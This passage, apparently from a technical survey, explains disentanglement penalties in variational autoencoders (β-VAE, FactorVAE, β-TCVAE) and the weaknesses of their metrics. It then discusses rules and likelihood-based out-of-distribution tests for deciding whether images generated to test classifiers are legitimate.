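Suppose two latent coordinates are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Each matches the standard normal prior on its own, so the per-coordinate divergences are zero, and the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives uncorrelated coordinates with variances 1.8 and 0.2. The total correlation is then zero, and the per-coordinate divergences add up to 0.51 nats. The total divergence from the prior is the same because rotation doesn't change a standard normal. A β-VAE weights both terms equally, so this part of its objective doesn't favour either set of axes. An extra penalty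 on total correlation would favour the rotated axes.

β multiplies all three terms. Pushing down the total correlation makes the coordinates more independent, which tends to separate factors that themselves vary independently. Pushing down the mutual information removes detail from the code, and this is what harms reconstruction. At some point it harms disentanglement too, because a code that has lost a factor can't give it a coordinate. Kim and Mnih conclude that disentanglement peaks at some β above 1, where the reconstructions are already worse than a plain VAE's.

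An obvious remedy is to leave the mutual information alone and penalise only the total correlation (TC) more heavily:

L = ELBO − γ TC

FactorVAE (Kim and Mnih) and β-TCVAE (Chen and colleagues) both maximise this objective. The ELBO already contains the total correlation once, so the weight β in β-TCVAE equals 1 + γ. This β has a different meaning from the β in a β-VAE, so it makes no sense to copy a value from one to the other.

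A low total correlation is weak evidence of disentanglement by itself. Kim and Mnih point out that it is also zero when all but one of the latent coordinates have collapsed to the prior. Comparing methods by total correlation is therefore fair only when their reconstruction errors are similar.

### FactorVAE and β-TCVAE

The total correlation is hard to compute because it depends on q(z), the average of the encoder's distributions for all the training images. Computing q(z) exactly at one point takes a pass through the whole training set, which for dSprites is 737,280 images.

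FactorVAE estimates the total correlation with an extra network, a discriminator. Each training step encodes a batch of images and draws one code for each, which gives samples from q(z). It then takes a second batch of codes and shuffles each coordinate separately across the batch, so that a code may get its slant from one digit and its thickness from another. Shuffling breaks the dependence between coordinates but leaves the distribution of each one intact, so the shuffled codes are approximately samples from ∏ q(z_j). The discriminator learns to output h(z), the probability that z is unshuffled. For an ideal discriminator h/(1 − h) equals q(z)/∏ q(z_j), and therefore

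TC ≈ average of ln [h(z)/(1 − h(z))] over unshuffled codes

If the discriminator can't tell the two kinds apart, h is ½ everywhere and the estimate is zero. If it gives every unshuffled code a probability of 0.9, the estimate is ln 9, or 2.2 nats. The encoder learns to lower the estimate while the discriminator keeps adapting. Adversarial training like this can be unstable in GANs, but Kim and Mnih found it stable with batches of 64 and ten coordinates. They attribute this to the small latent space, in which the two distributions overlap. Their discriminator consistently underestimated the true total correlation, but the true value still fell during training, and it fell further with a larger γ.

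β-TCVAE needs no second network. For a batch of M images out of N, it estimates the density at the code z_i, drawn for image x_i, as

q(z_i) ≈ (1/NM) Σ_j q(z_i | x_j)

where j runs over the batch. Averaging over images chosen at random would usually miss x_i itself, whose term is by far the largest, and so give a value that is much too low. Here the batch always contains x_i, and the factor 1/N corrects for having put it there. The same calculation on one coordinate at a time gives the marginal densities. The resulting estimate of the average of ln q(z) is biased downwards, but it adds no settings to tune. Kim and Mnih report that they also tried estimating q(z) from a batch and that it did not work for them.

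On dSprites, with ten random starts per setting, the best averages on Kim and Mnih's own disentanglement score were about 0.82 for FactorVAE (γ = 40) and 0.73 for the β-VAE (β = 4), both at a reconstruction error of about 45. Both methods found the two position coordinates and scale, but they struggled with rotation and could not reliably capture shape, probably the factor a classifier's developer would care about most. On 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 rendered scenes with coloured objects, walls and floors, the two methods' best average scores were similar, and FactorVAE's reconstruction error was only 1.5% lower (3,515 against 3,570).

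Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE also scored higher than the β-VAE on dSprites and on synthetic faces. The difference was clearest at high penalty weights, where the β-VAE's latent code had lost too much information. Half of the β-TCVAE runs could still score poorly. In the same experiments, FactorVAE did worse than the β-VAE on dSprites. Chen and colleagues attributed this to their fully connected network, since Kim and Mnih had used a convolutional one. So the ranking of the methods seems to depend on the architecture.

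Some of the differences visible in the images matter for testing. On pictures of chairs, β-TCVAE learned coordinates for the chair's material and for the rotation of a swivel chair's legs, which the β-VAE had missed. On CelebA, the β-VAE had trouble producing completely bald heads, whereas β-TCVAE could extend the same change far enough to show bald women. Testers want rare combinations like this. But some of these changes involved moving a coordinate six standard deviations from the mean, where a cut-off rule based on the prior would reject the code.

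### How the scores can mislead

The *FactorVAE score* requires a dataset with known factors. To compute it, one picks a factor, say scale, and generates a batch of images that share a scale but differ randomly in everything else. One then encodes the images, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, and finds the coordinate that varies least within the batch. In a disentangled model, this should be the coordinate for scale. After many batches, each coordinate is assigned the factor that was most often fixed when that coordinate varied least. The score is the share of batches for which this assignment gives the correct factor.

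The score depends on which coordinate varies least, but not on how little it varies. Suppose the coordinates are 0.8s + 0.6t and 0.8t − 0.6s, a rotation of slant s and thickness t by about 37 degrees. When s is the same for the whole batch, the variances fall to 0.36 and 0.64, so the first coordinate always varies least. When t is the same, the second always does. The score is therefore a perfect 1, even though sweeping the first coordinate changes thickness three-quarters as much as slant.

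The *mutual information gap* (MIG) would catch this. For each factor it takes the coordinate that carries the most information about the factor and the coordinate that carries the second most:

MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_first; v_k) − I(z_second; v_k)] / H(v_k)

Dividing by H(v_k), the factor's entropy, keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the rotated example, slant shares 0.51 nats with the first coordinate and 0.22 with the second, so the gap is small. With perfect alignment, the second number would be zero.

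But MIG doesn't penalize a coordinate for encoding two factors. dSprites has three shapes and six scales, so a single coordinate with eighteen well-separated values could encode every combination. If no other coordinate carried information about either factor, the gaps for shape and scale would both be 1, even though moving along that coordinate would change shape and scale together.

Both scores also test the encoder, while a search uses the decoder, sometimes at codes that no real image maps to. Computing either score requires the true factors, which are unknown for MNIST and CelebA. Kim and Mnih see no alternative for such data to inspecting sweeps by eye, though they consider this too subjective to compare methods reliably.

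Scores on an older measure of disentanglement can differ widely from what people see. Irina Higgins and colleagues, who introduced the β-VAE, trained a linear classifier to identify which factor a set of image pairs had in common, and used its accuracy as the score. Kim and Mnih showed a model that ignored rotation completely and still scored 100%, because the classifier could identify the missing factor by elimination. In *β-VAE Reproducibility*, Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021) compared near-perfect scores on dSprites with printed sweeps and judged that generally only two of the five factors were well disentangled.

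Fil and colleagues were repeating the original β-VAE experiments. With the original's fully connected network, they got these accuracies (in per cent):

| Method | Original, 4 factors | Repeat, 4 factors (mean) | Repeat, 4 factors (median) | Repeat, all 5 factors (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE (β = 1) | 61.6 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 64.3 |
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 99.2 | 89.1 | 95.2 | 74.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 84.9 | 89.0 | 89.9 | 69.8 |

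Higgins and colleagues left out shape, the hardest factor, and discarded the worst half of their training runs, and mentioned both only in an appendix. With every run included, the β-VAE's mean accuracy on four factors was almost the same as that of principal component analysis, a linear method. A convolutional network often came close to 100%. Fil and colleagues used only four random starts, and the β-VAE's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 16 points, so the exact ranking isn't very reliable.

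### Why images alone cannot fix the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled images alone. Their proof relies mainly on rotating the latent variables.

Let z follow a standard normal distribution in two or more dimensions, and suppose each coordinate of z controls one factor in the images made by the decoder D. Let A be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space, and suppose none of its entries is zero. Then z′ = Az is also standard normal, because its covariance is AAᵀ = I. The decoder D′(z′) = D(Aᵀz′) makes the same images as D with the same probabilities. But since A has no zero entries, every coordinate of z depends on every coordinate of z′, so changing one coordinate of z′ changes all the factors.

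The two decoders imply exactly the same distribution of images, so a training method that receives only images can't determine which decoder produced them, however many images it receives. The representation it learns will therefore be entangled with respect to at least one of the decoders. The same problem arises with any continuous prior whose coordinates are independent. If the prior isn't normal, the proof converts each coordinate to a normal one, rotates, and converts back.

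The theorem covers arbitrary datasets and models. Locatello and colleagues accept that disentanglement may still be possible in practice if the data have some structure and the model has a built-in preference that fits it. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also accepts that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution. The theorem therefore does not explain why β-VAEs so often find sensible axes on simple data.

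### What the diagonal encoder adds

*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces the preference to the encoder, which treats the coordinates as independent for each image. Together with the random noise in the code, this pushes the decoder towards local orthogonality, an effect the VAE was not designed to have. Small moves along different coordinates then change the image in perpendicular directions, much as in principal component analysis.

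The linear model makes the effect easy to calculate. For example, two directions in image space might have variances 4 and 1, with β = 1 and σ² = 0.1. If each latent coordinate controls one direction, the exact distribution of codes given an image has variances 0.1/4 = 0.025 and 0.1/1 = 0.1. Its coordinates are independent, so a diagonal encoder can match it. If the latent space is rotated by 45 degrees, the decoder still makes the same images with the same probabilities, as in the theorem. But the coordinates of the exact distribution are now correlated, and a diagonal encoder can't represent the correlation. Its best fit leaves a KL divergence of ½ ln(25²/(40 × 10)) = 0.22 nats, where 40 and 10 are the inverses of the two variances and 25 is their average.

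The ELBO is log p(x) minus this divergence, so the rotated model's ELBO is 0.22 nats lower per image. The theorem concerns log p(x), which is the same for both models, but training maximises the ELBO.

If both directions had the same variance, the ellipse would be a circle, rotating it would have no effect, and the axes would be arbitrary. Burgess and colleagues had earlier made a similar but less formal argument. They suggested that factors which contribute differently to reconstruction need different amounts of noise, and a diagonal encoder can provide these only if the factors lie on separate coordinates.

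The preferred axes depend on how the pixels change, so they may not match the factors a person would name. If slant and width change many of the same pixels, the perpendicular directions may mix the two. Good axes on dSprites are therefore weak evidence that the axes will be good on photographs.

### How much of a good score is luck

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with the same architecture, combining six methods (including the β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the capacity schedule) with six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 random starts. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. No method was consistently best, and models with poor settings often outscored models with good settings because of a lucky random start.

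Identifying a well-disentangled run without labels is the harder problem. None of the reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO or the total correlation consistently predicted the disentanglement scores. The best settings from one run matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when reused with a new random seed on the same dataset and metric. On a different dataset, they did so 59.3% of the time, not much better than chance.

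For most methods, a stronger penalty lowered the total correlation of codes drawn from the encoder's distribution but raised it for the encoder's means, where a search from a seed usually starts.

Most of these datasets were synthetic and fairly simple. On a harder one, MPI3DToy, which has rendered robot scenes with seven factors, Fil and colleagues got their best disentanglement scores at β = 0.1. They suggest that the reconstruction loss is larger there relative to the KL term, but restoring the balance would then require a higher β. Their other suggestion, that a model has to reconstruct images reasonably well before it can separate their factors, is more convincing. If so, reconstruction and disentanglement conflict only beyond a certain quality of reconstruction.

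A tester is in a better position than these results imply, because a tester can use labels. Labels for handwritten digits take little effort to produce. The tester can shear real digits by known angles, thicken their strokes by known amounts, and record which latent coordinates change. Doing this for ten or twenty training runs and keeping the best one is likely to help more than switching penalties.

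### Sharper images from a diffusion decoder

VAEs trained on real photographs produce poor images at any β. Fil and colleagues measured an FID of 171 on CIFAR-10 at β = 1 and 221 at β = 4, compared with 29 for a GAN of similar age. One solution is to generate the image with a diffusion model and use the β-VAE only to organise the latent code.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback*, start from a diffusion autoencoder. Its encoder summarises the image in a code of 512 numbers, which the denoising network receives as an extra input. They train a β-VAE on the same kind of images and add a loss that pulls the autoencoder's code towards the β-VAE's. They also use the diffusion model to guide the β-VAE, raising its capacity target as the diffusion model removes noise from the image.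 After training they discard the β-VAE.

On CelebA this model, CL-Dis, scored an FID of 6.5, compared with 136.2 for a β-VAE. A plain VAE with no extra penalty scored 132.8, so nearly all of the gain must come from the diffusion decoder. On 3D Shapes, CL-Dis had a FactorVAE score of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for β-TCVAE and 0.84 for FactorVAE. So a model can produce much sharper images than a VAE and still separate the factors well, at least on synthetic scenes.

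The evidence for disentanglement on photographs is weaker. Jin and colleagues show sweeps in which only the eyes or the mouth change, and propose a score based on how many pixels change strongly when the code shifts. It was 0.018 for CL-Dis and 0.161 for the original diffusion autoencoder. The score rewards changes confined to a small area, so a coordinate that added both a smile and a moustache could score well, while one that only turned the head would score badly. FID does not test reconstruction either, because a diffusion decoder can add a plausible crossbar that the seed never had.

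### Which tests depend on the axes

Some ways of testing read the latent coordinates one by one, so they need each coordinate to control a single property of the image. In a one-coordinate sweep, the tester varies one coordinate, holds the others fixed, and notes where the prediction changes. If that coordinate mixes slant with thickness, the tester learns that the classifier fails somewhere along it, but not whether slant or thickness is responsible. Naming a failure ("heavy, slanted 4s") from its coordinates also requires separate properties, although a tester can instead fit an explanatory direction to the failures afterwards.

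Combinatorial coverage measures, such as Input Distribution Coverage, give the percentage of combinations of, say, high, middle and low values of each pair of coordinates that the tests include. Suppose the coordinates are slant and thickness, with cuts at −1 and 1. A digit at (1.5, 1.5) is in the high–high cell and a digit at (1.2, 0.4) is in the high–middle cell. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees moves the digits to (2.1, 0) and (1.1, −0.6), which are in the same cell. A test set containing only the second digit would then cover that cell without including a digit that is high in both slant and thickness. The percentage can still be computed on the rotated axes, but it no longer measures coverage of combinations that someone chose to test.

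Gradient search doesn't depend on the axes in this way. Let f(z) be the quantity the search tries to raise, for instance the classifier's loss on D(z). In rotated coordinates z′ = Az the same function is f′(z′) = f(Aᵀz′), and its gradient is A∇f(z). One step of size η gives

z′ + η∇f′(z′) = A(z + η∇f(z))

This step is the old one rotated, and the decoder turns both codes into the same image, so the search visits the same images in the same order. Gaussian mutation adds noise sε, with ε drawn from a standard normal. Rotating ε leaves its distribution unchanged, so the search has the same chance of reaching any given image. Rotation also preserves the code's length and its distance from the seed, so a limit on either has the same effect as before.

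The argument fails for searches that treat coordinates separately. SINVAD's hill-climbing procedure depends on the axes because it changes one latent coordinate at a time. A genetic algorithm that swaps coordinates between two parents, an optimiser such as Adam that rescales each coordinate's gradient, and limits placed on each coordinate also depend on the axes. Scaling the steps by the encoder's standard deviations is otherwise good practice, but it too ties the search to the axes unless one rotates the scaling with them. Entangled axes may change the results of these methods, but not necessarily for the worse.

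The invariance applies to one model described in two coordinate systems. Two models trained with different penalties differ in more than their axes, because the one with the higher β has usually also lost detail. A gradient search loses that detail and gains nothing from disentanglement. For sweeps and combinatorial coverage, disentanglement may be worth the lost detail. In that case, an extra penalty on total correlation is a better first choice than a high β, since it preserves more of the image's detail in the code.

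A tester who wants both can train two models. The first, with a low β, finds the failures. The second, a disentangled one, encodes the failing images so that the tester can read off their slant and thickness. This works only for properties that the second model encodes. If it does not encode crossbars, a group of failures on crossed sevens will look like ordinary sevens. The tester can detect this by comparing each failing image with the second model's reconstruction, which will lack the crossbar.

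## Deciding which generated images count as legitimate

Every cut-off rule for the accepted set approximates an ideal that Song and colleagues defined formally.

### The legitimate set and the ideal generator

Let I be the set of all images of a given size. Some of them form the legitimate set O. An oracle o, which stands for human judgement, gives each image in O its true label o(x). With f for the classifier, the failures are

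{x in O : f(x) ≠ o(x)}

An ideal conditional generator g takes a code z and a class y, and its range is exactly O:

O = {g(z, y) : all codes z, all classes y}, with o(g(z, y)) = y

With such a generator, a tester could list every failure by finding all pairs (z, y) for which f(g(z, y)) ≠ y, without anyone having to look at the images.

The ideal assumes that the generator makes only legitimate images with the intended labels, and that it can make every legitimate image. If the generator makes smudges, or draws a 9 when asked for a 4, the search reports failures that aren't real, but a person who looks at the images will catch them. The search also misses failures on any legitimate images the generator can't make, and nothing in the results shows that they were missed. Finding no failures is therefore weaker evidence that the classifier is reliable when the generator covers a narrower range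 of legitimate images.

Which images belong to O also depends on how much agreement is required among labellers. Song and colleagues accepted the majority vote of five labellers, but all five agreed on only about half of the images that the search produced, so requiring unanimity would make O much smaller.

Song and colleagues also argue that when the classifier disagrees with the intended label, the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the generator. They consider a linear map with m inputs and n outputs, whose weights are independent and no larger than K. If each input changes by at most ε, then with probability 1 − δ the average change per output is at most

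εKm + 4εK √(m(m ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n)

A generator has few inputs and many outputs, while a classifier has many inputs and few outputs. With δ = 0.01, the bound on the change in output is about 112εK for a generator that maps 100 latent coordinates to 784 pixels. It is about 1,610εK for a classifier that maps 784 pixels to ten scores, so the classifier's output may move much further for the same size of input change.

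This is weak support for trusting the intended label. Both numbers are upper limits, the weights of trained networks are not independent, and a small average change in the pixels can close the top of a 4, making it look like a 9. Song and colleagues call their assumptions strong. In the VAE search by Maryam and colleagues, people confirmed only 36 of 99 disagreements as classifier errors, so the generator was usually at fault.

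### Four rules

| Rule | Accepted set | What it wrongly admits | What it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Every image the generator can make | Smudges from remote codes | Styles the generator never learned |
| Prior mass | Images from codes where the prior puts most of its probability | Smudges from gaps between clusters | Rare styles with extreme codes |
| Score threshold | Images with a high enough likelihood or reconstruction score | Plain images from outside the classes | Rare or finely detailed images |
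| Seed distance | Images from codes close to a trusted seed | Images that have changed class | Everything far from a seed |

The range rule applies the ideal literally, with no cut-off. A VAE's Gaussian decoder gives every array of pixels some probability, however small, so the rule excludes images only if "can make" refers to the decoder's mean image D(z). Even then it admits too many images, because the decoder also returns images for codes far from any seen in training.

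The seed rule accepts only codes within a chosen distance of a seed whose image somebody has already checked. Song and colleagues used a looser version with a GAN. They started from a random code z⁰ and added the penalty

(1/m) Σ_i max(|z_i − z_i⁰| − ε, 0)

where m is now the number of latent coordinates. The penalty is zero while every coordinate stays within ε of its starting value, and ε was 0.1 for MNIST. Its stated purpose was variety, since without it the search might arrive at the same image every time. But nobody had looked at the image that z⁰ produces, so its label was only assumed.

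No single distance suits every seed, since some 4s lie closer to the border with 9 than others.

### Where the prior puts its mass

The prior-mass rule is easy to get wrong because high-dimensional normal distributions behave unlike one-dimensional ones. Take a code of 100 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its squared norm, the sum of the squared coordinates, has mean 100 and variance 200. The norm itself is therefore about 10, with a standard deviation of about

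√200 / (2 × 10) ≈ 0.7

About 95% of codes drawn from the prior have norms between 8.6 and 11.4, so they lie in a thin shell around the centre. The prior density is e^50 times higher at the centre than at norm 10, but the region around the centre has so little volume that a random code practically never falls there.

Many programs instead clamp each coordinate to between −3 and 3, an interval that contains a single normal variable 99.7% of the time. In 100 dimensions, however, nearly all of the resulting cube lies far outside the shell, since a code drawn uniformly from it has a norm of about √300, or 17. At a corner of the cube, where every coordinate is at its limit, the norm is 3 × √100 = 30, which is 28 standard deviations above the typical norm. A gradient search that keeps moving in one direction will end at or near a corner.

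The clamp also rejects about a quarter of the codes that the decoder was trained to handle, because the chance that all 100 coordinates of a code drawn from the prior lie within ±3 is 0.9973^100, or 76%. A limit of ±3.9 would keep 99% of these codes.

Limiting both the norm and the coordinates is better than limiting either alone. A limit on the norm alone would admit the code (10, 0, 0, …, 0), which has a typical length but one extremely unlikely coordinate. Requiring a norm between 8 and 12 and every coordinate within ±3.9 excludes both this code and the corners of the cube, and keeps nearly all draws from the prior.

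Some ordinary search steps take a code off the shell without any single large move. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.3 to every coordinate raises the squared norm by 9 on average, so ten such steps take a code from norm 10 to nearly 14. Averaging two codes drawn from the prior shortens the norm to about 7, so a smudge at the halfway point may be due to the short norm and not to a gap between two digits. Rescaling the new code to norm 10 avoids both problems. Moving inwards from the shell is often less harmful than moving outwards, and GAN users sometimes draw codes closer to the centre to get cleaner images (truncation).

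For a VAE, the limits on the latent norm should come from encoded images as well as the prior. A collapsed coordinate has an encoder mean of 0 for every image. If 60 of the 100 coordinates have collapsed, the mean codes of real digits have norms of at most about √40, or 6.3, so a shell from 8 to 12 would reject nearly every real digit. The tester can avoid this by applying the rule only to the active coordinates and setting the limits from the mean codes of held-out images.

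None of this closes the gaps that a low β leaves between clusters of encoded digits. A code with a typical norm and typical coordinates can still lie in one of these gaps.

### A threshold on reconstruction

One can also judge the image instead of the code. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) did this with a VAE and used it to check the output of three earlier test generators.

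Their score is the *reconstruction probability*. The program encodes the image x, draws a code z, and computes p(x|z), the density that the decoder gives to the original pixels. Here the decoder returns both a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel. The average of log p(x|z) over codes is the reconstruction term of the ELBO. The score omits the KL term, so an image with a very unusual code can get a high score if the decoder rebuilds it well.

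To set the threshold, Dola and colleagues scored the MNIST test images together with images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in the same format. For the classifiers trained on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, they used CIFAR-10 as the anomaly dataset. They chose the threshold with the highest F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if few images of either kind fall on the wrong side of the threshold. They repeated the procedure with PixelCNN++, which computes the likelihood of an image directly.

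| | VAE, MNIST | VAE, SVHN | PixelCNN++, MNIST | PixelCNN++, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-measure | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Real test images rejected | 0.3% | 2.4% | 0.14% | 2% |
| Anomaly images accepted | 1.42% | 6.19% | 0.56% | 10.66% |

They applied the VAE's threshold to tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a tool that combines actual runs of a network with symbolic reasoning about them. The tests targeted four MNIST and four SVHN classifiers. On average, the VAE rejected 42% of the tests as invalid, but the rate varied widely. It rejected every DeepConcolic test. On MNIST, it rejected more than 90% of DeepXplore's tests with pasted patches and less than 1% of those with blacked-out squares. For DLFuzz, the rate was between 36% and 46% on three of the MNIST classifiers and below 1% on the fourth.

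Invalid tests can also make a test set look more thorough than it is. Dola and colleagues compared valid and invalid tests on neuron coverage (the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a set level) and on three refinements of it. The invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones in 72% of the comparisons.

They then built the score into the search. DeepXplore already climbs the gradient of an objective that rewards disagreement between several classifiers and the activation of new neurons. Dola and colleagues added a term:

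objective = DeepXplore's objective + λ × p(x|z)

At each step the program encodes the current image, computes the score, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the sum. It keeps an image if the classifiers disagree about it and its reconstruction probability is above the threshold. It stops searching from a seed if it finds no such image within 30 steps. The VAE only scores the images, and the search takes place in pixel space.

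They ran both versions on 200 seeds per dataset and discarded DeepXplore's invalid tests before counting. The new version produced 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. The MNIST ratio is large partly because DeepXplore found so few valid tests there. In the runs with listed times, it found 1, 3 and 3 on three of the MNIST classifiers, compared with 29, 54 and 56 for the new version. On the fourth, the count rose from 29 to 52.

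### When the same model guides and judges

In these experiments, the same VAE guided the search and decided which tests were valid. The claim that the new method generates only valid tests is therefore true by construction. The search looks for images with a high score, so it can end up with images that the VAE overrates. The ratios of 5.6 and 1.6 are based on images that this VAE accepts, and people might accept fewer of them.

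The problem should be worse for a search in the VAE's own latent space. In the linear model, real images vary in directions that the code does not capture, which adds to their reconstruction error. Images made by the decoder do not vary in those directions, so for ordinary codes they tend to reconstruct better than real images. A threshold set on real digits would then accept almost everything the decoder makes, including smudges. The images should be checked with a separate model, preferably of another type, that was not used in the search.

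Even a separate model for judging legitimacy may have been tested on images unlike those it has to judge. The VAE and PixelCNN++ both separated MNIST digits from clothing with an F-measure of 0.99, but PixelCNN++ rejected every DLFuzz test for all four MNIST classifiers, including the classifier for which the VAE had rejected less than 1%. Performance at separating digits from clothing is evidently a poor guide to how a model will judge altered digits. The clothing images were too easy to reject, since a search for failures on digits produces smudged and broken digits.

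PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from the ones before it, so DLFuzz's faint noise over a plain black background probably lowers an image's likelihood a great deal, though a person would hardly notice it. Dola and colleagues call a test invalid if it lies outside the training distribution, whereas a legitimate input only has to be recognisable, so a noisy 4 can be legitimate but invalid in their sense. How often such automatic validators agree with people has to be measured separately.

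### Foreign images with higher likelihood

Dola and colleagues chose MNIST and SVHN partly because generative models trained on these datasets avoid a known problem. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models on one dataset and measured the likelihood of images from another. Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow (an invertible network that gives the exact likelihood of an image). They expressed likelihood in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one pixel value, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

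| Glow trained on | Its own test images | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | SVHN: 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | MNIST: 1.833 |

A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles thus gave house numbers a higher likelihood than new photographs of the same subjects. The difference between 3.464 and 2.389 bits per dimension is about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. VAEs and PixelCNNs behaved the same way. Averaging five Glow models changed almost nothing, and stopping the training early would not have helped either, since SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

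The effect runs in only one direction. Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images, which is why a house-number classifier was a safe choice for Dola and colleagues. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, however, a likelihood threshold would admit images containing none of the classifier's objects, and a search that rewards likelihood would drift towards plain, low-contrast pictures.

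Nalisnick and colleagues explain the effect by variance. Suppose a model treats each pixel as normal with mean 0 and variance 1, which fits its training data perfectly, and the foreign images have the same mean but variance 0.25. Apart from a shared constant, the average log density per pixel is −0.5 for the training data and −0.125 for the foreign images, so the foreign images score 0.375 nats higher per pixel. SVHN has roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance, so they say that it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They also raised the likelihood of both datasets by making the images greyer. Their derivation is a rough approximation, and its simple conclusion holds only for a restricted kind of flow.

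An identity about entropy gives a more general account. Let P be the training distribution, Q the foreign one, p the model and H the entropy. Then

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = H(Q) − H(P) + KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p)

The left side should be positive for likelihood to separate the datasets. But if the foreign images are much simpler than the training images, H(Q) is much smaller than H(P), and this difference in entropy can outweigh the divergences. This can happen even for a perfect model, for which KL(P ‖ p) is zero. This explanation fits the observation in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) that foreign data score higher particularly when they are simpler than the training set.

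Other researchers blame the models. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an example in which the best-fitting normal distribution has its highest density at 0, a value highly atypical of the data. An image halfway between a 4 and a 9 might score well for the same reason, if the model has smoothed over the gap between the two clusters and put density there.

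### Repairs, and the question in 2025 and 2026

If the mass of a distribution lies in a shell, a likelihood can be too high as well as too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) base a test on this in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They estimate the model's entropy by averaging −log p(x) over the training set, compute the same average over a batch of new images, and reject the batch if the two differ by more than a threshold. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches of held-out real images.

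With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected all ten-image batches from SVHN but only 42% of two-image batches. It rejected about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. A tester has to judge generated images one at a time, and the test is presumably even weaker on single images. It also fails at any batch size if the model's likelihoods for the foreign images have the same distribution as those for images like its training data. When models trained on FashionMNIST were given pictures of letters, the test rejected 99% of two-image batches with a VAE but 1% with a PixelCNN. Increasing the batch size to 25 did not improve the PixelCNN result.

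*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalised the typicality test and found that the generalised version worked well in the earlier experiments. The failures of plain likelihood therefore don't prove that a model is badly fitted. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes later work that disputes this and attributes the failures to estimation error. It also lists a third explanation, that low-level features common to many datasets dominate the likelihood.

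Several repairs compare an image's likelihood with another quantity. A likelihood-ratio test divides it by the likelihood under a second model trained on perturbed images, so that features common to both cancel out. The Watanabe–Akaike information criterion penalises images on which several independently trained models disagree, which requires training all of those models. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its published performance. *The Signal in the Noise* instead tests whether the images' latent codes fit their expected distribution.

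*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) finds that partly trained flows, with a score computed layer by layer, match fully trained ones and mostly beat them. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), which appeared eight years after the problem came to light, uses the entropy identity to show that raising the entropy of the foreign data improves detection, and checks this on ten pairs of datasets.

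Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that better density models will solve this problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image is foreign depends on the ratio p(x|foreign)/p(x), which p(x) alone doesn't determine. Changing the scale on which pixels are measured also changes the density but not the ratio.

In their simplest example, the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the foreign data have mean 2 and the same variance. The correct model has mean 0, and it gives a random foreign point a lower likelihood than a random training point 85% of the time. Moving the model's mean towards minus infinity makes it fit the data very badly but raises this figure to 92%, because the ranking then depends only on how large a point's value is. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with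 features of ImageNet photographs, where detection improved steadily as they made the density model worse. Detection also failed badly when they used the training loss of a diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, as the score.

In all of these experiments, the task is to detect images from another dataset. A tester has a narrower problem, because the candidates come from a generator trained on the right classes and will not include house numbers. The results still remove the main reason for trusting a likelihood threshold, which is the belief that a better model of the data must also be better at identifying legitimate images.

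### Rare but legitimate inputs

A threshold that keeps 99.7% of real images can still discard many of the classifier's known failures, because the rejected 0.3% is unlikely to be a random sample. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, it would reject thirty digits, presumably among the oddest. The most accurate MNIST classifier that Dola and colleagues tested was 99.08% accurate, so it mislabelled 92 digits. If all thirty rejected digits were among those 92, the threshold would remove about a third of the known failures.

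Suppose crossed sevens are 0.5% of the digits in use, and the classifier gets 20% of them wrong, compared with 0.4% of all other digits. Crossed sevens then account for a fifth of all errors. A threshold that rejected every crossed seven would miss all of those errors but raise the rejection rate on real digits by only half a percentage point. The loss would not be apparent from any F-measure computed on the whole test set.

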